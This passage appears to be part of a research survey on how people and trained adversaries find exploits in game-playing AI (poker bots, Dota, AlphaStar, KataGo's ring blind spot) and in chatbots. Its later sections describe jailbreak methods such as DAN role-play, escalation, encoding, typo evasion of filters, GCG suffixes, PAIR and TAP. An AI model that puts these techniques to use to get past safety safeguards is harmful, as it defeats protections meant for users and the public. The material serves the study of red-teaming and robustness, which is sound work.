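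DeepStack did much better on the same test. It recomputes its strategy at each decision from the actual cards and bets, using a neural network to estimate the value of play beyond the next few actions. LBR lost to it by at least 383 mbb per hand under every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. This does not prove that DeepStack has no weaknesses, because LBR can lose to an exploitable bot. Lisý and Bowling had also tested a bot that distinguished every card but used only a few bet sizes, with both sides limited to those sizes. LBR lost 536 mbb per hand to that bot, although a full best response would have won 90.

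The professionals did not find a clear weakness in DeepStack either. It beat them by 492 mbb per hand, although most did not finish the requested 3,000 hands and only the top three won prizes. Moravčík and colleagues also used AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of the luck in the cards and in the bot's random choices. This cut the overall margin of error from ±220 to ±40, which would otherwise have taken 30 times as many hands. Martin Sturc, the best of those who finished, had won 515 mbb per hand in chips, a result that could easily have led a player to believe he had found an exploit. After the correction, his estimated result was a loss of 70 mbb per hand.

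Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an attacker instead of writing rules for one. If the bot's strategy stays fixed, an agent that learns to win as much as possible from it is learning a best response. Their program samples the bot's possible cards from the exact probabilities, searches ahead, and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Without poker-specific advice about when to wait, it won 1,259 mbb per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. LBR had won 763 without the waiting rule and 4,020 with the rule and a shorter list of bets. An attacker trained with the same method beat a strong Go program in about 90% of games.

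### What the professionals added in poker

The professionals' best discovery, that the bots handled unusual bet sizes badly, was a real weakness that calculation also found. Against the bot that distinguished every card, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand, but it won 2,403 when it could use bet sizes the bot did not know. LBR also won thousands of mbb per hand from the competition bots using only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything). Those bots almost always knew these actions and rarely had to translate them, so most of their losses came from grouping cards. Polk had noticed one effect of card grouping in Claudico's bluffs, but playing against the bot could not show how much it lost from card grouping overall.

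None of these matches exposed a weakness that computation is known to be unable to find. But people did contribute explanations. Polk and Ganzfried examined the logs of two hands and traced the errors to a wrong pot size, whereas LBR's main output is an amount won. Lisý and Bowling had to design further tests themselves to separate the losses caused by card grouping from those caused by bet translation.

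The amounts won are also a poor comparison of skill. The professionals won 92 mbb per hand from Claudico, while LBR won over 3,000 from similar bots and never played Claudico. LBR had access to how each bot would act with every possible pair of cards, but the professionals could see only what Claudico did with the cards it was dealt.

### Crowds against video-game bots

Exploits are much harder to compute in video games than in poker. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have exact rules and a clear winner, but players act many times a minute for much of an hour and see only part of the map. Nobody can list all the possible situations, so developers invited people to look for exploits.

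In 2017 OpenAI built a bot that beat top professionals in one-against-one games of Dota 2. At that year's world championship, OpenAI let players try to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Some won by luring the bot's creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march down the map, into chasing them in a long line. While the creeps were away, the bot's tower gradually fell. Others bought two cheap items that let them outrun the bot and kill it early. The bot had learned by playing against itself and had probably met few opponents who behaved like this.

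OpenAI repeated the experiment on a larger scale with OpenAI Five, which controlled a full team of five and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. A few days later, it opened the bot to the public for a four-day event called OpenAI Five Arena, to see whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and the bot won 99.4% of them, counting games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, so some won more than once. Only about one game in 170 ended in a human win, so repeated wins suggest that a team was very strong or had found something that worked. Most teams had little chance to find anything, because they played an average of 2.3 games each.

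Grzegorz Komincz, a professional StarCraft II player known as MaNa, found an exploit in Google DeepMind's AlphaStar during a single game. He had lost to the program 5–0 in December 2018. In a live rematch the next month, he repeatedly flew two powerful units into its base and lifted them out when its army came back to defend. The army kept turning round instead of attacking, which gave him time to build a stronger one and win. He was playing a new version that had trained for less time and had to move its view around the map as a person does, so his win is weak evidence about the version that had beaten him.

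DeepMind later automated this kind of probing. For the version of AlphaStar it published in late 2019, it trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then trained against them. The exploiters started from a network that had learned to imitate human games, so they did not have to learn StarCraft from scratch. Attackers trained against a single opponent later beat KataGo, and GPT-Red applied a similar contest to language models.

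That starting point matters for exploits like the train of creeps. An agent that explores at random would have to lead the creeps around for a long time before the tower fell and the agent learned that the idea worked. A person who knows that creeps chase players and that undefended towers fall can work out the whole plan before trying it.

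## Go: blind spots found by people and by trained adversaries, 2016 to today

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) treats that match as the point when machines became superhuman at Go. Lee won only the fourth game, after his 78th move, a stone wedged into the middle of the board that AlphaGo answered badly. The move was brilliant but not a reliable exploit, because the weakness appeared in one position of one game, and players could not try to reach such a position again since DeepMind never released that version of AlphaGo.

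Anyone could download later programs, such as Leela Zero and David Wu's KataGo (2019), and play against them as often as they liked.

### What players noticed first

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a safe group alive and a doomed one dead. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

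The early programs were bad at ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, one player chases a group that has only one way to run, and each pair of moves repeats the same shape one step further along a diagonal. The group dies if the diagonal reaches the edge of the board, but if it reaches a friendly stone, the group escapes and usually leaves the chaser's position badly damaged. A person can see the outcome by looking along the diagonal. A program has to search dozens of moves ahead or learn how a stone on the far side of the board affects the ladder. According to Wang and colleagues, programs got ladders wrong even when they examined thousands of positions per move. A user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, mentions specialists who could force Leela Zero into a ladder. Wu dealt with the problem in KataGo by writing a separate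 ladder reader and feeding its results to the network.

Openings also caused trouble. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is an extremely complicated opening sequence in which a player falls behind without certain unusual moves. Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training. According to posts in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, such additions were routine: Wu collected positions, usually from professional games, in which a person had found a better move than KataGo's analysis, and started some of KataGo's training games from them. AlphaZero needed the same kind of training for Penrose's chess fortress.

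Before 2022, somebody had also noticed that Go programs misjudge large groups that form a ring. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled that the weakness "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". He had then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and all made the same mistake. In another post, quoted in luigi's thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he called it a frequent misjudgement, like ladders. He did not say who found it, and he was recalling events from a couple of years earlier. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness when they began their attack.

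### From odd positions to an opponent

The idea for the attack on KataGo came from a board that Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, had built by hand and that KataGo misplayed. Wang and colleagues show a similar board, on which Black has several separate columns of stones. Black can always join them by answering each White move in a gap at the other point of that gap. Once the columns are joined, Black captures a large white group and wins. The method is trivial for a person, but Black must follow it without error for many moves. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games.

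Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, automated the search for positions where adding two "meaningless" stones makes a Go program play much worse. This resembles the consistency checks on chess engines. The researchers tested thousands of altered boards and found that the programs made basic mistakes even when they searched ahead.

Wang and colleagues had two objections to this as an attack. It worked when KataGo examined fewer than 50 positions per move, which is a small number. And a real opponent can't place KataGo's stones. An attacker who could would be able to simply make KataGo play the worst move available. A real exploit has to start from an empty board and reach the bad position through legal moves, while KataGo chooses its own replies.

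### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo's network has two main outputs for any position. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value is the estimated chance of winning. A tree search then improves on both. It adds one position at a time (each is a "visit"), and when it chooses which move c to look at next for its own side, it takes the one with the highest

V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

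where V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n(c) is the number of those that come after c, and α is a constant. The second term makes the search try moves it has neglected, but it is small for moves that the policy considers unlikely.

In ordinary training, the program plays against itself, and its search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search chose its own moves by the usual formula but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's actual policy. Suppose a plan works unless KataGo plays one saving move, which its network would play 5% of the time. An ordinary search that finds the saving move rejects the plan, but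 the adversary's search pursues it because it works 95% of the time.

To do this, the attacker needs a copy of KataGo to query on any position, but doesn't need its internal weights. The adversary's model of KataGo is slightly weaker than the real system because it leaves out the search KataGo normally does before it moves. Including that search made the adversary stronger but took far too much computation to use in training.

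The adversary began with random weights, so it would have lost every game to the finished KataGo and learned little. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public. When it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. After training for 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for areas that still had enemy stones in them, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

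Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Some critics therefore argued that KataGo had behaved as a person would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

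Passing too early was a real error, but a little more search nearly eliminated it. The adversary won 15% of games when KataGo examined 8 positions per move, and almost none when KataGo examined 32 or more. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

This manual patch closed the first hole in KataGo, so a newly trained adversary had to find a different way to win.

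### The ring

Adam Gleave, who managed the project, wrote in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team doubted the method could beat the patched KataGo and considered cancelling the second run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

Wang and colleagues had an expert look at games from different stages of the training. Early wins followed no pattern that he could explain. About 40% of the way through, the adversary consistently led KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded it with stones that KataGo could capture immediately, and took the whole group when KataGo failed to defend. This method beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched. The ring appeared about halfway through training but didn't work well against search until nearly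 the end. The whole run used 2,223 V100 GPU days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In a typical game, the adversary plays so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards is dead. KataGo's stones close around it and join up into a ring. At move 74 the adversary begins to surround the ring from outside, which takes more than a hundred moves. The ring then has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere. Up to move 189, but not after, KataGo can save the ring and win easily with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

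More search helped KataGo, but slowly.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware when it searches 10 million positions, and by one estimate it is superhuman when it searches only 64. Wang and colleagues also tested it on five board positions in which it had one last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even after searching a billion positions for each move.

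The search formula shows how this can happen. Suppose α is 1 and an unexamined move starts 0.2 behind the current favourite. If we ignore the favourite's own small bonus, the search first tries the neglected move when P × √(N − 1) reaches 0.2. That takes about 100 positions for a saving move with a policy probability of 2%, and about 40,000 for one with 0.1%. Even then, the network may also misjudge the position after the saving move, so the search has to overcome the same problem again on the next move. Wu explained in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that if this happens several times in a row, 10 million positions might not be enough.

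### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wu's explanation is that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. It behaves roughly as if it started somewhere on the group and walked along it in every direction, adding up liberties until it reached the ends. A ring has no ends, so the walk goes round again and counts the same liberties two or three times.

Suppose KataGo's ring has 6 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 8. Each side is racing to capture the other, and KataGo loses even if it moves first, because it needs 8 moves and the adversary needs 6. A count that goes round the ring twice gives 12 liberties, which would put KataGo well ahead and let it safely play somewhere else.

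According to a comment on *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, two different rules fit nearly all the training data. One counts each empty point next to the group once. The other adds up numbers from neighbour to neighbour. The rules agree in normal play, so training hardly favours the correct one. In *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain large rings that are not already safe for some other reason.

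Decent evidence supports the part about the ring. Wu edited many positions by hand and described in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* how the big error appeared when he added the stone that closed a ring, but not when KataGo's stones surrounded something without closing. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones and were otherwise equivalent, and many versions of KataGo scored the two very differently. Inside the network, the differences were concentrated in a few channels of one late layer. Double counting is still a guess about what those channels compute, and Wu himself called it unproven.

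### A person takes over the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. His plan was to make a small group for KataGo to surround, surround the ring that resulted, and secure the capture before KataGo reacted, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games this way against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000 positions per move.

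The adversary's attack worked much less often against other programs. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Any win is remarkable for a player this weak. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, on KGS, where the public played over 2,300 games against it. But Leela Zero and ELF misjudge rings just as KataGo does, so the attack should have worked far more often.

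An experienced player gave the likely reason in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The adversary had memorised sequences that worked because of KataGo's particular habits. It left openings that KataGo would not use, and often lost a won position several times before winning. A different program could find the refutation by chance, with no sign that it had seen the danger. Human attackers removed these chances once they were winning. They were usually less reliable than the adversary at setting up the ring, but the methods they developed with practice seemed to work against more opponents.

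Wang and colleagues' figures fit this account. When they trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo, its win rate against the old one fell from 97% to 56%, although the old one was just as vulnerable as before. Pelrine had understood why the attack worked, so he didn't need a copy of the new target or another training run. Other people soon used the ring to beat ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

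### Three attempts to defend

Wu began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training in December 2022. He had spent hours preparing them, including variants in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. At first, 0.08% of training games started from these positions. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new forms of the ring and he added those too. Graphs he posted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* show that the network overcorrected at one stage and treated many rings as dead that should have lived.

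By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 games of a test against the new KataGo playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of its games, still using a ring.

Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The first was Wu's retrained KataGo. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its games played against the latest adversary, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. All the earlier victims used convolutional networks, which pass information across the board in small steps, and Wu had suspected that this design caused the miscounting.

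| Target | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | ring, larger | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring with a tiny inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, long and thin | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, long and thin | 4,096 | 4% |
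| Transformer program | ring with dense surroundings | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer also lost to rings, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. It even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Wang's and Tseng's teams both suspect self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently.

The gift attack is the only one in the table without a ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo could normally recapture one, but here that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by that rule, and the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. The attack weakens when KataGo searches more.

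To find more varied attacks, Tseng and colleagues started the gift attacker and the one that uses the long thin ring from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned about rings. The second attacker found rings again by itself. From 2022 to 2024, trained attackers produced many effective attacks but exposed only a handful of different weaknesses. The variants of the ring look nearly the same to a person and are equally easy for a person to defend against, but they differed enough that each one worked against the defended networks. A tester counting distinct failures would have to decide whether these variants count as one failure or several.

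In the nine-round arms race, training attackers to find new exploits took 18 times as much computing as training defenders against known ones. Pelrine again reproduced attacks by hand, both on the retrained KataGo and on the transformer. People could therefore adapt an attack to a new target with far fewer resources than a training run takes, provided they already understood that type of attack.

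### Would players have found the ring by themselves?

KataGo had been public for about three years when the adversary beat it, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness, and concluded that trained attackers may be an important way to find flaws that are hard to spot. But if Wu's memory is right, people had found the misjudgement a year or two earlier without any adversary, though nobody had turned it into a way of winning games.

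Part of the reason is that individual players hardly ever saw it. At Wu's rate of less than 0.1%, someone who reviewed 500 games a year with KataGo would see a dangerous ring less than once in two years. A million games could contain several hundred, so it isn't surprising that somebody noticed. But that person would have seen only a wrong score in an unusual position, with no sign that a player could create it on purpose.

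A person trying to find such a trap gets almost no feedback. The attacker gives up most of the board and spends over a hundred moves on the trap, while KataGo's estimate shows a hopeless loss. If the trap fails, the attacker loses badly, just as they would with a worthless idea. The poker professionals could at least look at their winnings, though these were noisy. The adversary avoided this problem by starting against weak versions of KataGo, which fell for crude attempts. Players could have practised the same way, since the old versions were free to download, but they would have needed a reason to think it worthwhile.

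An organised search by human players might well have found the weakness. Wu thought the error was easy to understand for anyone who knew how such networks process a board, and a large ring is a natural test for anyone asking how a network counts liberties. A hundred strong players with a list of odd shapes would probably have tried rings eventually. But they would have had to lose games for weeks without knowing whether any idea on the list was good, and experts did not agree that there was anything to find. Gleave recalled that about half of the people who commented on his plan thought success extremely unlikely, while the other half said such weaknesses obviously existed and were not worth demonstrating.

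Soon after the games became public, amateurs in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* worked out a method of attack from the published positions. One made KataGo lose a huge group but still lost the game, having neglected the rest of the board. Another beat a KataGo bot that examined 50 positions per move. A player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attack about two months before newspapers covered Pelrine's wins.

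## Jailbreak communities and the first automated attacks, 2022–2024

Amateur Go players could learn the ring attack from published games, but they needed some skill at Go to use it. Attacking a chatbot took only a few sentences of plain English. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, and others copied and varied them.

### Sharing and copying

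*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 of the people most active in attacking models, held in December 2022 and January 2023. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Attention also mattered. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped to be hired to do this work. One participant thought at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared them to improvising actors who keep reworking the same idea.

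Inie and colleagues sorted what these people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. In role-play, the model plays a character with no rules. Gradual escalation starts with a harmless request and asks for slightly more in each message. Disguise hides the request, for example in an encoding or in computer code. Other techniques rely on persuasion or on invented worlds with different morals. An attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and most participants kept no orderly record of what they tried. One participant relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". The interviews show how people chose their attempts, but not how often those attempts succeeded.

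*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts. Of these accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

Many of the prompts were variations on each other. Grouping them by wording gave 131 clusters, of which only 11 contained at least nine prompts. The most widespread cluster grew from "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a role-play prompt about a character who ignores OpenAI's rules. It appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and a month later variants were circulating on other forums and on Discord. Prompts typically reached the collection websites about three weeks after appearing on Reddit or Discord. One Discord group asked its members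 to keep their prompts off public platforms, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Popular prompts were only slightly better than obscure ones. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters got answers to 68.5% of forbidden questions on average, and a sample from the small clusters got 64.4%. Both figures overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of those were requests for legal opinions or political campaign material. On questions about illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

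By November 2023 OpenAI had largely stopped these prompts. On that month's version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate for the large clusters fell to 10.3%, far below the rate for the bare questions. The model refused to work out 1 + 1 if the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised them. Small changes in wording often got past it. Typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Three prompts from the small clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. Fast copying may have made jailbreaks stop working sooner by giving OpenAI more examples to recognise.

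### Prizes and points

Contests gave people a reason to write far more attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people, who wrote about 600,000 prompts. In each of ten challenges, a model had a task such as translation, and contestants had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. A program could check the result, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

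Contestants solved nine of the challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. The organisers suspected that people gave up because partial progress was so hard. Someone looking for the ring trap in Go would have had the same problem.

The scoring rules shaped the attacks people invented. Attacks on ChatGPT earned double points, but ChatGPT tended to add text after the required phrase, which made the attempt invalid. One team took advantage of the limit on the combined length of a model's prompt and reply by padding the prompt until there was only room for the phrase. The trick depended on the short limits of the time, but it helped contestants raise their scores considerably. In another challenge, the system put a backslash before every character, which made English hard for the model to process. Contestants switched to Chinese, where each character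 carries more meaning.

Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques. Only 7.7% of the prompts in the practice area worked, compared with 83% of those submitted for points. Contestants wrote most prompts by hand, but some teams built software to test them in bulk or help shorten them.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) turned prompt injection into an online game. Each player had a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo and wrote instructions telling the model when to grant access. Other players, who did not know the access code, stole money by getting the model to grant access anyway. The players produced 46,457 defences and 126,808 attacks, of which only 69,906 were distinct.

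Players also studied the attacks used to rob their own accounts, took out the useful parts and combined them with others. At first most players simply asked for access. Then a role-play attack spread in which the model was a talking door. Later, players switched to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly, which came from a list published online. Toyer and colleagues found 16 strategies in a set of 3,912 successful attacks.

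The top players soon reused the same attacks on weakly defended accounts. The designers responded by restricting attacks on lower-ranked accounts, for example by banning vowels. Because the game rewarded only success, these players had tried a narrower range of attacks, much as a trained attacker does after mode collapse. Many of the attacks were also specific to one model, and GPT-4 was already much better at resisting them in 2023.

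### Suffixes built from gradients

The first automated attack to work reliably on chatbots produced text that no person would write. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request. The program looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Once a model has begun that way, it usually continues with the forbidden answer. The program makes this number as small as possible:

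loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

If the probability of the opening rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. The program can therefore measure progress long before the attack works, which a person who sees only refusals cannot do.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 640,000 one-token changes. Testing them all at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then runs the model on 512 changes picked at random from the shortlist and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The search ends after 500 steps. AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost the same way but chooses one position in advance at each step. It succeeded on 25% of one set of targets, compared with 88% for GCG.

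GCG has to test each candidate because swapping a token is a large change, and a gradient reliably predicts only the effects of small changes. Image attacks avoid this problem and can adjust far more values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while the suffix has 20 tokens.

GCG needs the model's parameters, but suffixes built on open models sometimes worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude, but their grader was lenient. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the 29 stock phrases, such as apologies, that the grader checked for. The grader counted any reply with none of these phrases as a success, even if the reply was useless. In a later test with a stricter grader and newer models, GCG suffixes built on the open model Vicuna worked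 on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 4% of those to GPT-4.

### Models that rewrite prompts

That later test came from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced PAIR, a method in which one language model attacks another in ordinary English. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, the attacker receives the answer and the verdict, writes out what to improve and tries again. PAIR normally runs 30 conversations with up to three attempts each, so it uses at most 90 queries, compared with GCG's 256,000.

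PAIR tries many openings and makes few revisions, so its starting instructions matter a great deal. Chao and colleagues chose the kinds of attack and left the wording to the attacker model. They wrote three sets of instructions, based on logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play, and included examples with explanations of why they might work.

They also tested ten of the most successful templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks. The table gives the share of 100 forbidden requests that each method got the model to answer. The last column is the average for the ten templates.

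| Target | PAIR | GCG | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | not tested | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 51% | not tested | 20% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 48% | not tested | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | not tested | 0% |

PAIR could revise its prompts for each target, while the templates were fixed and already public, so the result on GPT-4 doesn't show that PAIR was better than a person. The test also used the same version of GPT-3.5 on which Shen and colleagues found that most popular jailbreaks had stopped working. A fair comparison would have let people revise their prompts too, as Chao and colleagues partly acknowledged by calling the templates only a reference point. The absolute rates may also be too low, since the grader missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts recognised in a separate check.

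*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added a filtering step. Its program, TAP, develops several versions of a prompt and drops the ones that look unlikely to work before sending the rest to the target. This automates part of the judgement that the interviewed jailbreakers called intuition. TAP succeeded on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with fewer queries than earlier methods of its kind. *TRAP* (2026) has since combined tree search with reinforcement learning.

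### A grid of attacks

PAIR and TAP stop when they find one prompt that works, so their results are little help in estimating how many weaknesses a model has. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes a program that instead collects many different attacks in a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other.

At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A judge model then compares the new prompt's results with those of the prompt already there, and the program keeps the better one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the rewriting works because an attack that succeeds on one topic often needs only small changes to work on another. The program also rejects prompts that are too similar to the ones they came from.

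One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had described a plan much like the program's grid a year earlier: list 10 or 20 approaches, list the sensitive topics, and work through every combination in a spreadsheet. The program could fill such a spreadsheet far faster than a person, but it could not add categories that its designers had not thought of. The original version also kept only one prompt per cell, so it threw away different attacks that fell in the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) identifies this as a limit on the original's variety.

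### People with several turns

By 2024, developers were reporting defences that blocked nearly all the standard automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional testers attack four of these defences. Most of the testers had examined at least three leading language models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. If an attempt only partly worked, a second tester started from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected the result.

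The table shows the share of 240 harmful requests that each side got the defended model to answer. A request counts in the last column if any of six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
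| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate of over 70% for people, against defences where the reported rates for automated attacks were in single digits. That summary fits LAT and CYGNET best, because people's success rate was only 52% against RR, and automated attacks did fairly well against DERTA. The figures for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' paper and may have been measured with different instructions to the model.

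The human and automated attacks also faced different conditions. People could spread an attack over several messages, and about 92% of their successes took more than one, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. People could also change how random the model's answers were. GCG and AutoPrompt had the advantage of access to the open models' internals. The grading was, if anything, stricter for the human attacks, because a GPT-4o filter rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved.

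Human and automated attacks differed even more in the resources they used. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, not counting failures, with no limit on queries. PAIR needed about 34 seconds and less than three cents per success against Vicuna, though Vicuna was a much easier target. Li and colleagues warn that a comparison with equal resources could have a different result, and say their findings do not show that human red-teaming is superior.

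The study is strong evidence that the defences were weaker than they had seemed. It can't show how much of the gap between people and programs came from human creativity and how much from the extra turns. Separating the two would have required limiting people to one message or giving the programs several. Later contests came closer to a fair comparison by testing people and programs against the same defences.

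The testers' comments do suggest one advantage that had little to do with the number of turns, which is that they learned how each defence behaved and used that knowledge on later requests. The RR model produced gibberish after certain words, so testers worked out which words caused it and set up substitutes for them in the conversation. One tester's favourite trick, known as Opposite Day, often worked on CYGNET but almost never on LAT, where the tester found that asking for a particular tone worked instead. PAIR begins each request with an empty history, so it could not carry such discoveries over.

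The testers had more difficulty when they lacked specialist knowledge. In a separate test, they tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. They had 240 hours in total but no technical background in biosecurity. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the other defences.

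### From human trick to program

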